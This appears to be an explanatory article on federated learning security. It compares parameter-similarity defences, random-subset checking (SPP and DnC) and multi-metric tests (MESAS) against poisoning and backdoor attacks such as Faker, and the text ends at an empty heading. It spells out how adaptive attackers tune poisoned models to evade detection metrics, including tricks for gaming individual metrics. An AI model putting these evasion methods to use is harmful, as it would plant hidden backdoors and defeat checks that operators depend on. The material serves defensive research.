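# Checking a hidden random subset of a model's parameters to catch attackers who know the test

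## How models are screened by their parameters, and why a known test can be passed

A machine-learning model's parameters are a long list of numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does with any input. An organisation that receives a model from someone it doesn't fully trust can try to judge the model by these numbers alone. It computes a score from them, called the detection metric, and accepts the model if the score is in a normal range. In a variant of this practice, the organisation scores only a hidden random subset of the parameters. It picks the subset after the model arrives, so whoever built the model couldn't have known which parameters would be scored.

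The proposal comes from research on federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a model on their own data and a central server combines the copies. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, date the term to 2016 and list uses in Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier. They report that one round of training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices and that a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. The operator of such a system cannot vouch for every device in it.

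### One round, and what the server can see

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) divides a round into three steps. The server sends the current shared model, called the global model, to all or some of the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back either the resulting model, called the local model, or only the change from the global model, called the update. The server then combines what it receives into a new global model. The standard method is an average that gives more weight to clients with more training examples.

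Plain averaging has no resistance to a dishonest client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker can force any weighted average to any value. (In computer science, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.) An attacker who can see the other submissions can calculate and submit the vector that cancels them and produces the result it wants. An attacker who cannot see them can use a cruder method and multiply its own change by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it.

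In model poisoning, an attacker submits altered parameters to damage or subvert the global model. An untargeted attacker tries to make the model perform badly on all inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged but plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

Federated learning is designed to keep raw data with the client, so the server cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious submission. Some defences run each submission on clean examples held by the server, but not every server has such examples. Every server of this kind does have the submitted parameters, so many defences compare those, on the assumption that a poisoned local model will look unlike the honest ones.

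### Three similarity metrics

Treat a submitted model as a vector w of J numbers, and let r be the reference model, the one against which the server compares it. Three metrics do most of the work, each with a sum that runs over all J parameters:

- The L2 norm is the length of the vector: L(w) = √(Σ wⱼ²).
- The Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two vectors: E(w, r) = √(Σ (wⱼ − rⱼ)²).
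- The cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths: C(w, r) = Σ wⱼrⱼ / (L(w) × L(r)). It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose the reference is (2, 2, 2, 2) and a client submits (3, 3, 1, 1). The submission's norm is √(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = √20, or about 4.47, and the reference's norm is 4. Each number differs from the reference by 1, so the distance is √4 = 2. The products add up to 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16, so the cosine similarity is 16 / (4.47 × 4), or about 0.89.

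Norm clipping uses only the first metric. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) caps each update's length, or norm, at M by scaling down any longer update. This prevents an attacker from multiplying its change by a large factor. The paper tests the method on a network for handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round and one attacker present in every round. Honest updates mostly had norms below 2. Setting M to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but setting it to 5 did not stop it.

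Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, measures distances between submissions, so it needs no separate reference model. With n clients, of whom at most m are malicious, the server adds up each submission's squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and adopts the submission with the lowest total. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, that means the nearest 78. The sum includes only near neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send extreme vectors that drag the group's centre away, and an accomplice could then submit that false centre and have it adopted.

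In FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, the server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and trains on it in each round as a client would. This gives the server a trusted update to compare with the clients' updates. A client's weight in the average is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own update. If the vectors in the example above were updates, (3, 3, 1, 1) and a version twice as large, (6, 6, 2, 2), would both get a weight of 0.89 and shrink to roughly (2.7, 2.7, 0.9, 0.9), so an attacker would gain nothing by enlarging its update.

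Recent papers still use these rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes all three in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, and *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies FLTrust with 1,000 retained clean images as the root dataset.

### Attackers who know the test

Whether such a rule works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against manipulated inputs, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, limited only by the stated assumptions about the attacker's powers. Testing a defence against older attacks provides little evidence that it works, since nobody designed those attacks to defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published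 defences one at a time, reading each paper for reasons the defence might fail and then building an attack to exploit them.

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle now holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and defines what can count as a key. The key must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Randomness that the defender draws afresh for each use qualifies, provided the attacker is assumed to know its distribution, but one fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

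By that standard, the similarity rules are weak. Krum is a deterministic function of the submissions, and its threat model assumes the attacker knows it fully. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose the bound M at random, but they assume the attacker knows M and always stays within it. FLTrust has something like a secret, since clients never see the root dataset. But this secret offers little protection, because an attacker can train honestly on its own data for a round and often get an update that points in roughly the same direction as the server's.

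Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against adaptive attacks, using an existing framework that optimises malicious updates for whatever combining rule the server uses. Even with 60% of clients malicious and colluding, the error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, stayed at 0.04, the same as plain averaging without an attack. This is a strong result against one family of attacks, but it does not show what an attacker could do by targeting the metric itself.

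### Why very different models share a score

Each metric compresses J numbers into one, and a great many vectors compress to the same value. The running example already shows it:

| Submission | L2 norm | Distance to (2, 2, 2, 2) | Cosine similarity to (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3) | 4.47 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2, 2, 2) | 5.29 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
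| (6, 6, 2, 2) | 8.94 | 5.66 | 0.89 |

The first two rows agree on all three metrics although they differ in every position. The metrics overlap, so combining them helps less than combining three independent ones would. By the law of cosines, E² = L(w)² + L(r)² − 2 × L(w) × L(r) × C, so for a given reference r, the norm L(w) and the cosine similarity C determine the distance E, and the three scores impose only two conditions. In three dimensions, the vectors with a given length and a given angle to the reference form a ring around it. With J parameters, the ring becomes a sphere of J − 2 dimensions, so in a model with a million parameters an attacker can move in 999,998 independent directions without changing any of the three scores.

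The third row of the table shows a different weakness. Its distance is also 2, but the whole difference is in one number. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. Honest clients' submissions differ slightly in every parameter, and over J parameters these differences add up to a distance that grows with √J. The server has to tolerate that distance, or it would reject honest clients. An attacker can then use all of the tolerated distance on one parameter. If honest submissions to a million-parameter model typically differ by 0.01 per parameter, the ordinary distance between them is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a submission that is perfect everywhere else can be off by 10 in one parameter, a thousand times the usual difference.

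Sharing a score with an honest model does not make a model harmful. Some points on the ring are presumably harmless, so the attacker still has to find one that does damage.

### The Faker attack

In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) set out to show that finding one is easy. They list 24 defences that rely on at least one of the three metrics, and they call their attack Faker. The attacker first trains an honest local model, then alters its parameters by unequal amounts, so that they move far from their honest values while the score stays in the range the defence accepts. The attacker needs to know which defence the server runs, but does not need to see the server's reference model or anyone else's submission, because its own honest model stands in for both. Preparing a submission took between 0.015 and about 6 seconds on a desktop computer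 with a graphics card.

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and small networks for classifying images. Each client held examples of only five of the ten image classes, to imitate the uneven data of real deployments. The six defences were norm clipping, Krum, FLTrust and three others that rely on cosine similarity. Of these three, FLAME clusters submissions by direction, DiverseFL compares them with models the server trains on clean data, and ShieldFL uses direction to set their weights. Faker had a success rate of 100% against all six defences over 100 rounds.

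The definition of a successful attack varies with the defence. For norm clipping, FLTrust, FLAME and DiverseFL, the server must have accepted every poisoned submission in every round. For Krum, which adopts a single submission, the one it chose must have been poisoned. For ShieldFL, the poisoned model must have received a higher weight. Accepted submissions do not always cause harm. Two older attacks also got past FLTrust in every round, but on MNIST the error rate was no higher than without an attack. The error rates are therefore better evidence, and the table gives them for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes, so random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

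| Defence | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Faker | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| FLTrust | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| FLAME | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| DiverseFL | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| ShieldFL | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

On CIFAR-10, four of the six systems end up no better than guessing, though these networks were wrong more than half the time even before the attack. Results on MNIST are more mixed, and norm clipping loses only seven percentage points. Krum misclassifies nearly half the digits even without an attack, so its poor result under attack is only partly due to the attack. It probably does badly because it adopts a single client's model, and no client has seen more than five of the ten digits.

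The damage depends on the number of attackers and how evenly the data is spread across clients. Against FLTrust on MNIST, one attacker among the 100 clients raised the error rate from 0.09 to 0.10, five raised it to 0.41, and ten raised it to 0.90. When every client held all ten classes, 20 attackers raised it only from 0.07 to 0.12. Uneven data generally seems to help the attacker, but not consistently. The error rate under attack was 0.90 with five classes per client but only 0.34 with two, where the data is more uneven.

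Another reason for caution about the FLTrust numbers is that Cao and colleagues compute cosine similarity on updates, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as a score on the local models. All local models in a round start from the same global model, so they resemble one another far more than their updates do, and a test on whole models may therefore be easier to pass. Wang and colleagues also change norm clipping, discarding submissions whose norm is over the limit instead of shrinking them, and discarding those below four-fifths of the limit. This change matters less, since a submission designed to stay under the limit gets through either way.

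Even with those reservations, the attack works against rules built on each of the three metrics, because the attacker knows that every parameter enters the score and can offset a change in one with changes in others. Some researchers respond by keeping the tests public and combining several metrics that are hard to satisfy at once. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the metric but hiding which parameters it scores, in a scheme they call similarity of partial parameters. A fresh random choice of parameters in each round looks like the kind of key that Carlini and colleagues allow. Can it make a known metric useful again?

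## The case for checking a hidden random subset

Similarity of partial parameters (SPP) is meant to stop Faker by making the score unpredictable. The server computes its usual metric only on parameters it picks at random after all the submissions are in. An attacker whose changes cancel out over all J parameters can't arrange for them to cancel out over a subset the server hasn't chosen yet.

Supporters can point out that SPP adds to an existing defence, so a server that already runs Krum or FLTrust can adopt it without collecting new data. It also requires very little computation. The server has to keep secret only which parameters it draws; the attacker may know the metric, the threshold and the number of parameters checked.

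### How the procedure works

Wang and colleagues describe SPP in a few sentences. A round runs roughly like this:

1. The clients train their local models and submit them. The server waits until it has all of them, so that nobody can adjust a model after the draw.
2. The server picks a number J′ smaller than J and draws J′ of the J positions at random.
3. It computes its usual metric on those positions alone, for every submission and for the reference model if there is one.
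4. It discards the outliers and combines the remaining models in full, including the parameters it did not check.
5. In the next round it draws new positions, and it may change J′ as well.

The sampling fraction f is J′/J. If S is the set of drawn positions, the norm becomes L(w, S) = √(Σ wⱼ²), where the sum runs only over S, and the other two metrics change in the same way.

A norm limit meant for the whole model is far too high for a random half of the parameters. That half holds about half of the sum of squares, so its norm is smaller than the full norm by a factor of about √2. The simplest fix is to compare the submission's norm with the reference model's norm on the same positions. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem because it ignores length. Krum doesn't have it either, because it only ranks submissions against one another and all the distances shrink by about the same factor.

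### A four-parameter example

Suppose the reference model is (1, 1, 1, 1) and an attacker submits (1.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The submission's squares add up to 3.61 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 3.99, so its norm is 2.00, the same as the reference's to two decimals. A server that checks only the norm accepts the submission, even though every parameter differs from the reference by at least 50%.

If the server checks two of the four positions, it can choose from six pairs, and the reference's norm on each pair is √2, or about 1.41.

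| Positions drawn | Submitted values | Submission's norm | Difference from 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.9, 0.5 | 1.96 | +39% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.9, 0.3 | 1.92 | +36% |
| 1 and 4 | 1.9, 0.2 | 1.91 | +35% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.58 | −59% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.54 | −62% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36 | −75% |

A server that tolerates a difference of 20% rejects this model whichever pair it draws. The one oversized parameter makes up for the three undersized ones only when the server measures all four together. Pairs that include the oversized parameter are too long, and the others are too short.

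Other submissions are harder to catch. Take (3, 3, 1, 1) with the reference (2, 2, 2, 2). The pair of 3s is 50% too long and the pair of 1s is 50% too short, but each of the four mixed pairs is only 12% too long, as is the full vector. With the same 20% tolerance, a single draw catches this model one time in three. Drawing a new pair each round improves the odds. An attacker that submits much the same model for five rounds has a (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, chance of escaping every time, and federated training usually runs for hundreds of rounds. To get the full benefit, though, the server would have to exclude a client after catching it once. SPP as described only discards that round's model, so this attacker would still get its model accepted in two rounds out of three on average.

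The four-parameter example shows the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to how large the differences would be in a real model, because a random half of a million numbers resembles the whole much more closely than a random pair resembles a set of four.

### The argument that attackers cannot adapt

An attacker who knows about SPP could choose its own random subset and craft a model that scores well on it. Wang and colleagues reply that this subset is unlikely to be identical to the server's. If anything, that understates the odds against a match, because even a toy model with 100 parameters has about 10²⁹ possible subsets of 50.

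Faker uses the attacker's own honest model as a stand-in for the reference model. Wang and colleagues also argue that this approximation is good enough when the score covers all the parameters, because the attacker tuned them jointly, but becomes badly biased when the score covers only some of them.

Wang and colleagues' analysis shows that an attacker cannot reproduce the server's random choice of parameters, but this does not seem to prove SPP effective against Faker, as they claim. An attacker doesn't need to reproduce that choice if its model looks normal on most of the subsets the server might pick. A quantitative proof would use the sampling fraction, the server's tolerance and the size of the attacker's changes to limit the probability of a missed detection. Wang and colleagues give no such limit, so the case for SPP rests on their experiments.

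### The test against Faker

Wang and colleagues ran Faker with 10, 20 and 50 attackers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used the same six defences as in the attack experiments, again with 100 clients who each held five of the ten classes. The server checked about half of the parameters and discarded whatever it detected as malicious.

With 20 attackers, SPP cut FLTrust's error rate on MNIST from 0.90 to 0.10. It cut FLAME's error rate on Fashion-MNIST from 0.90 to 0.19, and norm clipping's on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.52, the same as its error rate with no attack. Each cell below shows how much higher the error rate was under Faker with SPP than with no attack, first for 20 attackers and then for 50. A minus sign means it was lower.

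| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | +0.02 / +0.22 | 0.00 / +0.02 | 0.00 / +0.03 |
| Norm clipping | 0.00 / +0.01 | +0.01 / +0.13 | 0.00 / +0.01 |
| FLTrust | +0.01 / +0.03 | +0.01 / +0.02 | 0.00 / +0.01 |
| FLAME | 0.00 / +0.03 | +0.01 / +0.04 | −0.06 / −0.04 |
| DiverseFL | 0.00 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.02 | 0.00 / +0.01 |
| ShieldFL | 0.00 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.03 | 0.00 / −0.01 |

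With 20 attackers, no error rate is more than 0.02 above its no-attack level. Even when half the clients are malicious, only Krum on MNIST and norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST get much worse. Taken at face value, these results show that SPP almost completely neutralises an attack that had beaten all six defences.

Wang and colleagues compared SPP with error-based rejection (ERR), an existing defence that runs each submission on clean data and rejects those with abnormal error rates. This is a demanding comparison, because ERR tests directly for the damage that an untargeted attacker wants to cause. SPP was much faster. Checking a quarter of the parameters took 0.015 seconds on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, while ERR took 1.118 and 2.76 seconds. Checking nine tenths of the parameters instead of one tenth raised SPP's time on MNIST only from 0.012 to 0.018 seconds. At this scale, the time saved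 is too small to justify checking only a subset, so the justification has to be security.

SPP and ERR have the same error rates to two decimal places in all 54 comparisons, which cover six defences, three datasets and three numbers of attackers. One possible innocent explanation is that both methods removed every poisoned model and no honest one, and the runs shared the same random starting points, so the server combined exactly the same models in both cases. This explanation is weaker where the error rate rose under attack, as it did to 0.70 with Krum on MNIST and to 0.32 with norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST. In those cases, either some poisoned models got through or the loss of half the clients did the damage. If poisoned models got through, the random-subset test and the clean-data test would have had to miss the same models, or at least equally harmful ones. The match is hard to interpret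 because the tables give single figures with no range across repeated runs.

It also isn't obvious why the score on a random half of the parameters should look so different, given how simple the attack was. To save time, the main experiments used a version of Faker with just two multipliers, one for a single layer of the network and another for everything else. A random half of the parameters contains both groups in almost the same proportions as the whole model. A version with a separate multiplier for every parameter did hardly any more damage to the unprotected defences. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it raised FLTrust's error rate from 0.60 to 0.63. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they tried that version against SPP.

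### What the experiments leave out

The results don't include false-alarm rates, and error rates are a poor substitute. With 50 attackers, even perfect detection leaves the server with only half of its clients, yet FLTrust's error rate on MNIST is 0.12, compared with 0.09 when all 100 clients are honest. If losing 50 clients raises the error rate by at most three percentage points, wrongly rejecting another ten would barely change it. Those ten clients would still be affected, particularly if the server kept rejecting the same people because their data was unusual.

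Wang and colleagues also do not report what share of the poisoned models SPP caught, or what threshold separated normal scores from abnormal ones. They tested error rates only with about half of the parameters checked, so we cannot tell how detection changes with the sampling fraction. They fairly describe the experiments as preliminary.

Small networks are a further limitation, and an appendix goes some way towards addressing it. It covers four harder datasets:

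- CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of small photographs
- HAM10000, about 10,000 images of skin lesions
- Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes of photographs
- Reuters, a collection of short news articles

The largest network Wang and colleagues tested was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters, which they used for Tiny ImageNet. They cut the number of clients to five, one of them malicious, because accuracy on these datasets fell sharply with more clients. Without SPP, Faker raised FLTrust's error rate from 0.61 to 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet and from 0.26 to 0.34 on HAM10000. They show the results with SPP only in a chart, and conclude from it that SPP reduces the damage. This is weak evidence that the method works beyond toy networks, because the tests had only one attacker among five clients.

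The SPP experiments are better than many in the literature, because they use several datasets and an attack that had just defeated six defences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 prominent papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% used only MNIST, which is so easy to learn that almost any defence looks good on it, and 40% used simplistic attacks. Zhang and colleagues likewise complain that researchers usually test a defence in isolation against a few attacks.

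But Faker was not designed to defeat SPP. In these experiments, the attacker knows which defense the server runs, such as FLTrust, and tunes its model to pass that defense's score over all the parameters. It does not know that the server will check a subset, and does not try to look normal on one. The most important thing missing from the evidence for SPP is a test against an attacker who knows everything except which subset the server will draw, as the standard of Carlini and colleagues requires.

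An attack on one version of ERR shows how much this can matter. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) examined a version of clean-data checking that works together with a robust combining rule. The server combines the submissions with and without a given client and compares the errors of the two resulting models. In the attack designed for this defence, every malicious client submits an enormous update. The combining rule throws these updates out in both cases, so leaving out any one attacker makes almost no difference, and malicious clients end up with nearly the same scores as honest ones. The server then accepts at least a few of the enormous updates, and those are enough to ruin the model. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, even though the defence had looked sound against older attacks. The ERR that Wang and colleagues describe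 evaluates each submission separately, so this attack should not work on it.

### Divide-and-conquer

The same paper proposes a defence called divide-and-conquer (DnC), which also checks a random subset of coordinates. A coordinate is one position in the vector a client submits. In DnC that vector is an update, so each coordinate is the change to one parameter. Unlike SPP, DnC has been tested against an attack that its own designers built to defeat it.

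DnC does not compare submissions with a reference model. It looks for the direction in which they vary most, on the reasoning that attackers can do serious harm only by pulling the average a long way in some direction, and that doing so spreads the submissions out along it. One pass has these steps:

1. Draw b coordinates at random and keep only those from each client's update.
2. Subtract the average of the shortened updates from each of them.
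3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into its main directions of variation.
4. Give each client an outlier score, which is the square of how far its shortened update lies from the average along v.
5. Remove the clients with the highest scores. The number removed is c × m, where m is the assumed number of attackers and c is a setting.

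The server can repeat the pass with fresh coordinates. It then keeps only the clients that survived every pass and averages their full updates.

Suppose there are five clients and the server draws two coordinates. Four honest clients have the values (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and an attacker has (6, 6). The average is (2.4, 2.4), and the submissions vary most along the diagonal, where both coordinates rise together. The honest clients' scores are 3.92, 1.62, 1.62 and 0.32, while the attacker's is 25.92, so removing the top score removes the attacker. If several attackers submit the same vector, they add to the variation along the diagonal. Krum is vulnerable to this tactic because identical attackers are one another's nearest neighbours, which lowers their distance totals.

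#### Speed or security

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduce the sampling mainly to reduce computation. They say the decomposition's running time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, which makes it impractical for updates with a million of them. Cutting a million coordinates to 10,000 would reduce that time by a factor of a million. The saving may be much smaller in practice, because with 100 clients a server can get the same outlier scores from a 100-by-100 table of dot products between updates, and the time to compute that table grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates.

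Their second reason, which is closer to security, is that the error guarantees of the older combining rules get worse as the number of coordinates grows. In the earlier example of honest submissions that differ by 0.01 per parameter, checking 10,000 parameters instead of a million would cut the ordinary distance between them from 10 to 1. This supports checking fewer coordinates, whether or not the attacker knows which ones.

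The DnC paper mentions secrecy only when presenting an attack on its own defence. It assumes there that the attacker knows the algorithm thoroughly but "cannot know the exact random indices" that the server uses. Hiding the indices is therefore part of DnC's threat model, but it was not the reason for sampling. The paper explains the repeated passes as a way to depend less on any one draw.

DnC has a quantitative guarantee, which SPP lacks. Let ε be the share of malicious updates, which must be below one half, and suppose that neither the honest nor the malicious updates have variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a threshold on the outlier score with less than a share ε of the honest updates above it and less than a share ε of the malicious ones below it. With 20% attackers, the averages must be about 5.5σ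 apart for the guarantee to hold. Attackers who stay closer than that may get through, but they move the combined model less. The guarantee covers only the coordinates the server analyses, so it does not show that two groups far apart over all coordinates remain far apart over a random sample.

#### An attacker who knows the defence

In the adaptive attack, the malicious clients know the DnC algorithm and every honest client's update. They all submit the honest average plus a harmful vector multiplied by a factor γ, and they search for the γ that does the most damage while DnC still keeps their updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assumed that 20% of the clients were malicious, set b to 10,000, and ran a single pass per round. Their MNIST network has about 407,000 parameters, so they sampled about 2.5% of them, much less than the half that SPP checked.

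The table shows how far the strongest attack lowered accuracy, in percentage points. "Best older rule" means whichever of seven earlier defences kept the highest accuracy under its own worst attack. Purchase is a set of shopping records, and AlexNet and VGG11 are standard image networks.

| Task | Accuracy with no attack | Loss with best older rule | Loss with DnC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
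| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.6% | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.5% | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 92.0% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 96.2% | 2.5 | 1.9 |

This is impressive for a defence that checks so few coordinates, and it is better evidence than any available for SPP, because the attacker knew about the defence. When the server used only 10 of the 50 clients in each round, the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy even less, by 3.4 points with AlexNet and 4.1 with VGG11.

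All of those tasks gave every client data of the same kind. But in FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, each client holds one person's handwriting. With DnC and no attack, accuracy was 86.6%. Attackers who knew the honest updates cut it by 78.6 points with the adaptive attack. A simpler attack that used no knowledge of the server's rule cut it by 79.3 points. It only kept the malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates within the range found among the honest ones. Because handwriting differs between people, the honest updates vary in so many directions that the malicious ones no longer stand out along any of them.

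When the attackers could not see the honest updates and had to estimate them from their own data, the adaptive attack caused a loss of only 10.2 points, and no attack caused a loss of more than 12.7. The server hid its choice of coordinates whether or not the attackers could see the honest updates, so the difference in losses came from the attackers' access to those updates. In most real systems, attackers cannot see other clients' updates.

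Later results for DnC are mixed. *DP2Guard* (2025) compares its method with DnC on MNIST with up to 40% malicious clients. At 40%, under three attacks not designed specifically against DnC, DnC's accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 94.1%, while plain averaging fell as low as 10.1%. FLTrust, which doesn't use sampling, did about equally well. However, DnC filters along only one direction in each pass, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attack that exploits this, so that malicious updates pointing in other directions stay in the average.

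DnC therefore shows that a defence can check a small random sample and still resist an informed attacker, at least when clients have similar data. How much hiding the sample contributes is unknown, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not run the same attack with the coordinates revealed. DnC also finds outliers differently from the older rules, which could account for its whole improvement over them.

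## The case for public tests that are hard to pass together

SPP and DnC stop an attacker from learning exactly what the server will measure. A rival approach makes every measurement public, but the server runs several tests at once, chosen so that an attacker who adjusts a model to pass one tends to fail another. Supporters of this approach assume that the attacker has read the server's code.

Leaking the code wouldn't break SPP either, so the disagreement is about where the security should come from. In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) argue that a sufficiently adaptable attacker can get past any defence that relies on only a few metrics. SPP can run on a single metric, so their argument could apply to it even if it hides the checked positions well.

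### Six metrics that interfere with one another

Their own defence, MESAS (short for Metric-Cascades), compares each local model with the global model from which the round started. It uses six metrics:

- EUCL is the Euclidean distance between the two models.
- COS is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
- COUNT is the number of parameters that training increased.
- VAR is the variance of the parameter values.
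- MAX is the largest change in any single parameter.
- MIN is the smallest change, ignoring parameters that did not change at all.

The server computes each metric for the whole model and again for every layer. Here are the whole-model scores for three submissions from the earlier example, with (2, 2, 2, 2) as the global model:

| Submission | EUCL | COS | COUNT | VAR | MAX | MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
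| (3, 3, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 3, 3) | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2, 2, 2) | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |

MAX exposes the third submission, which changes only one parameter, but the first two still match on all six metrics. With a real model, computing six metrics on each of 60 layers and on the whole model would impose 366 conditions on perhaps eleven million parameters, so many different models must still share any given set of scores. The case for MESAS is therefore that an attacker can't easily find a harmful model among them.

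Krauß and Dmitrienko give several reasons why the tests are hard to pass together. An attacker that shrinks its change to get a normal EUCL also alters COS, because the angle between its model and the global one changes. If it imitates a normal COS, its model may still lie on the wrong side of the global model, which shows up in COUNT. If it offsets an abnormal VAR with a few extreme values, those values show up in MAX or MIN.

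The usual way to adapt is to add the defence's metrics to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The attacker in their tests minimises

Loss = α × Loss(task) + (1 − α) × (λ₁ × Loss₁ + λ₂ × Loss₂ + …)

where the task loss covers both ordinary accuracy and the backdoor, and each numbered loss measures how far one metric is from its honest value. The weight α sets the balance between doing harm and escaping notice. The λ factors bring all the terms to the same scale, because training would otherwise ignore a term of 0.0001 next to one of 10.

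Even so, COUNT is difficult to train against. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves COUNT unchanged, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. MAX and MIN cause a milder problem, since the gradient of each affects only the parameter that is currently the largest or smallest.

### From scores to rejections

For each metric, MESAS tests whether the scores above the median are spread out in the same way as those below it, rather than setting a fixed limit. Suppose five honest clients have EUCL scores of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and four attackers have 12.0, 12.0, 12.1 and 12.1. The median is 10.2. Scores below it are 0.25 away on average, and scores above it are 1.85 away, which is a strong sign of two groups.

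The server checks for such differences by comparing the means with a t-test, then the variances with Levene's test, then the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It also looks for single scores more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a result is significant, the server splits the scores into two clusters and marks the smaller one as malicious. After checking all the metrics, it removes the marked models and repeats the process on the rest until no test finds anything.

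### Results against attackers who adapt

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with nine attackers among 20 clients. The table shows the backdoor's success rate (%) in the combined model after one attacked round.

| Attack | No defence | Krum | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of attackers' data poisoned | 42.9 | 83.5 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| 30% poisoned | 62.0 | 96.0 | 49.7 | 2.0 |
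| 30% poisoned, last layer copied from an honest model | 63.5 | 93.1 | 45.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% poisoned, trained to imitate honest EUCL | 83.7 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% poisoned, clients' data differ at random | 77.4 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 2.4 |

These are excellent results, particularly in the last row, where honest models differ greatly. But the adaptations in the table target weaknesses of other defences. When Krauß and Dmitrienko attacked MESAS itself, they brought COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX into the normal range together, and the attack then showed in VAR and COUNT. In a few runs they also controlled VAR, but this severely reduced ordinary accuracy, and they never managed to control COUNT as well.

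This is better evidence than SPP has, because someone tried to defeat the complete defence, but it shows only that one kind of search failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that an attacker can often get round a step with no useful gradient by substituting a smooth approximation during training. COUNT may also be easy to correct by hand after training. If training increased too many parameters, the attacker can take one that rose by 0.00001 and set it 0.00001 below its old value. That lowers COUNT by one, leaves EUCL, MAX and MIN unchanged, and should hardly affect anything else. This might not work if the backdoor depends on too many small changes, but the zero gradient alone doesn't rule it out.

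MESAS can also reject honest models. In a test with a blended-image trigger, it caught every poisoned model but rejected five of the eleven honest ones. In another test, one unusual honest model broke the method's assumption of an honest majority, and MESAS rejected 81% of the honest models. The operator also has to choose a significance level, and the right one seems to depend on how the data is spread across clients.

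Wang and colleagues list MESAS among similarity-based defences and credit it with using only Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, but they do not test Faker against it. The layer-by-layer scores would probably expose the simple two-multiplier version of Faker, but they might not expose a version tuned to all six metrics.

### Testing behaviour on clean data

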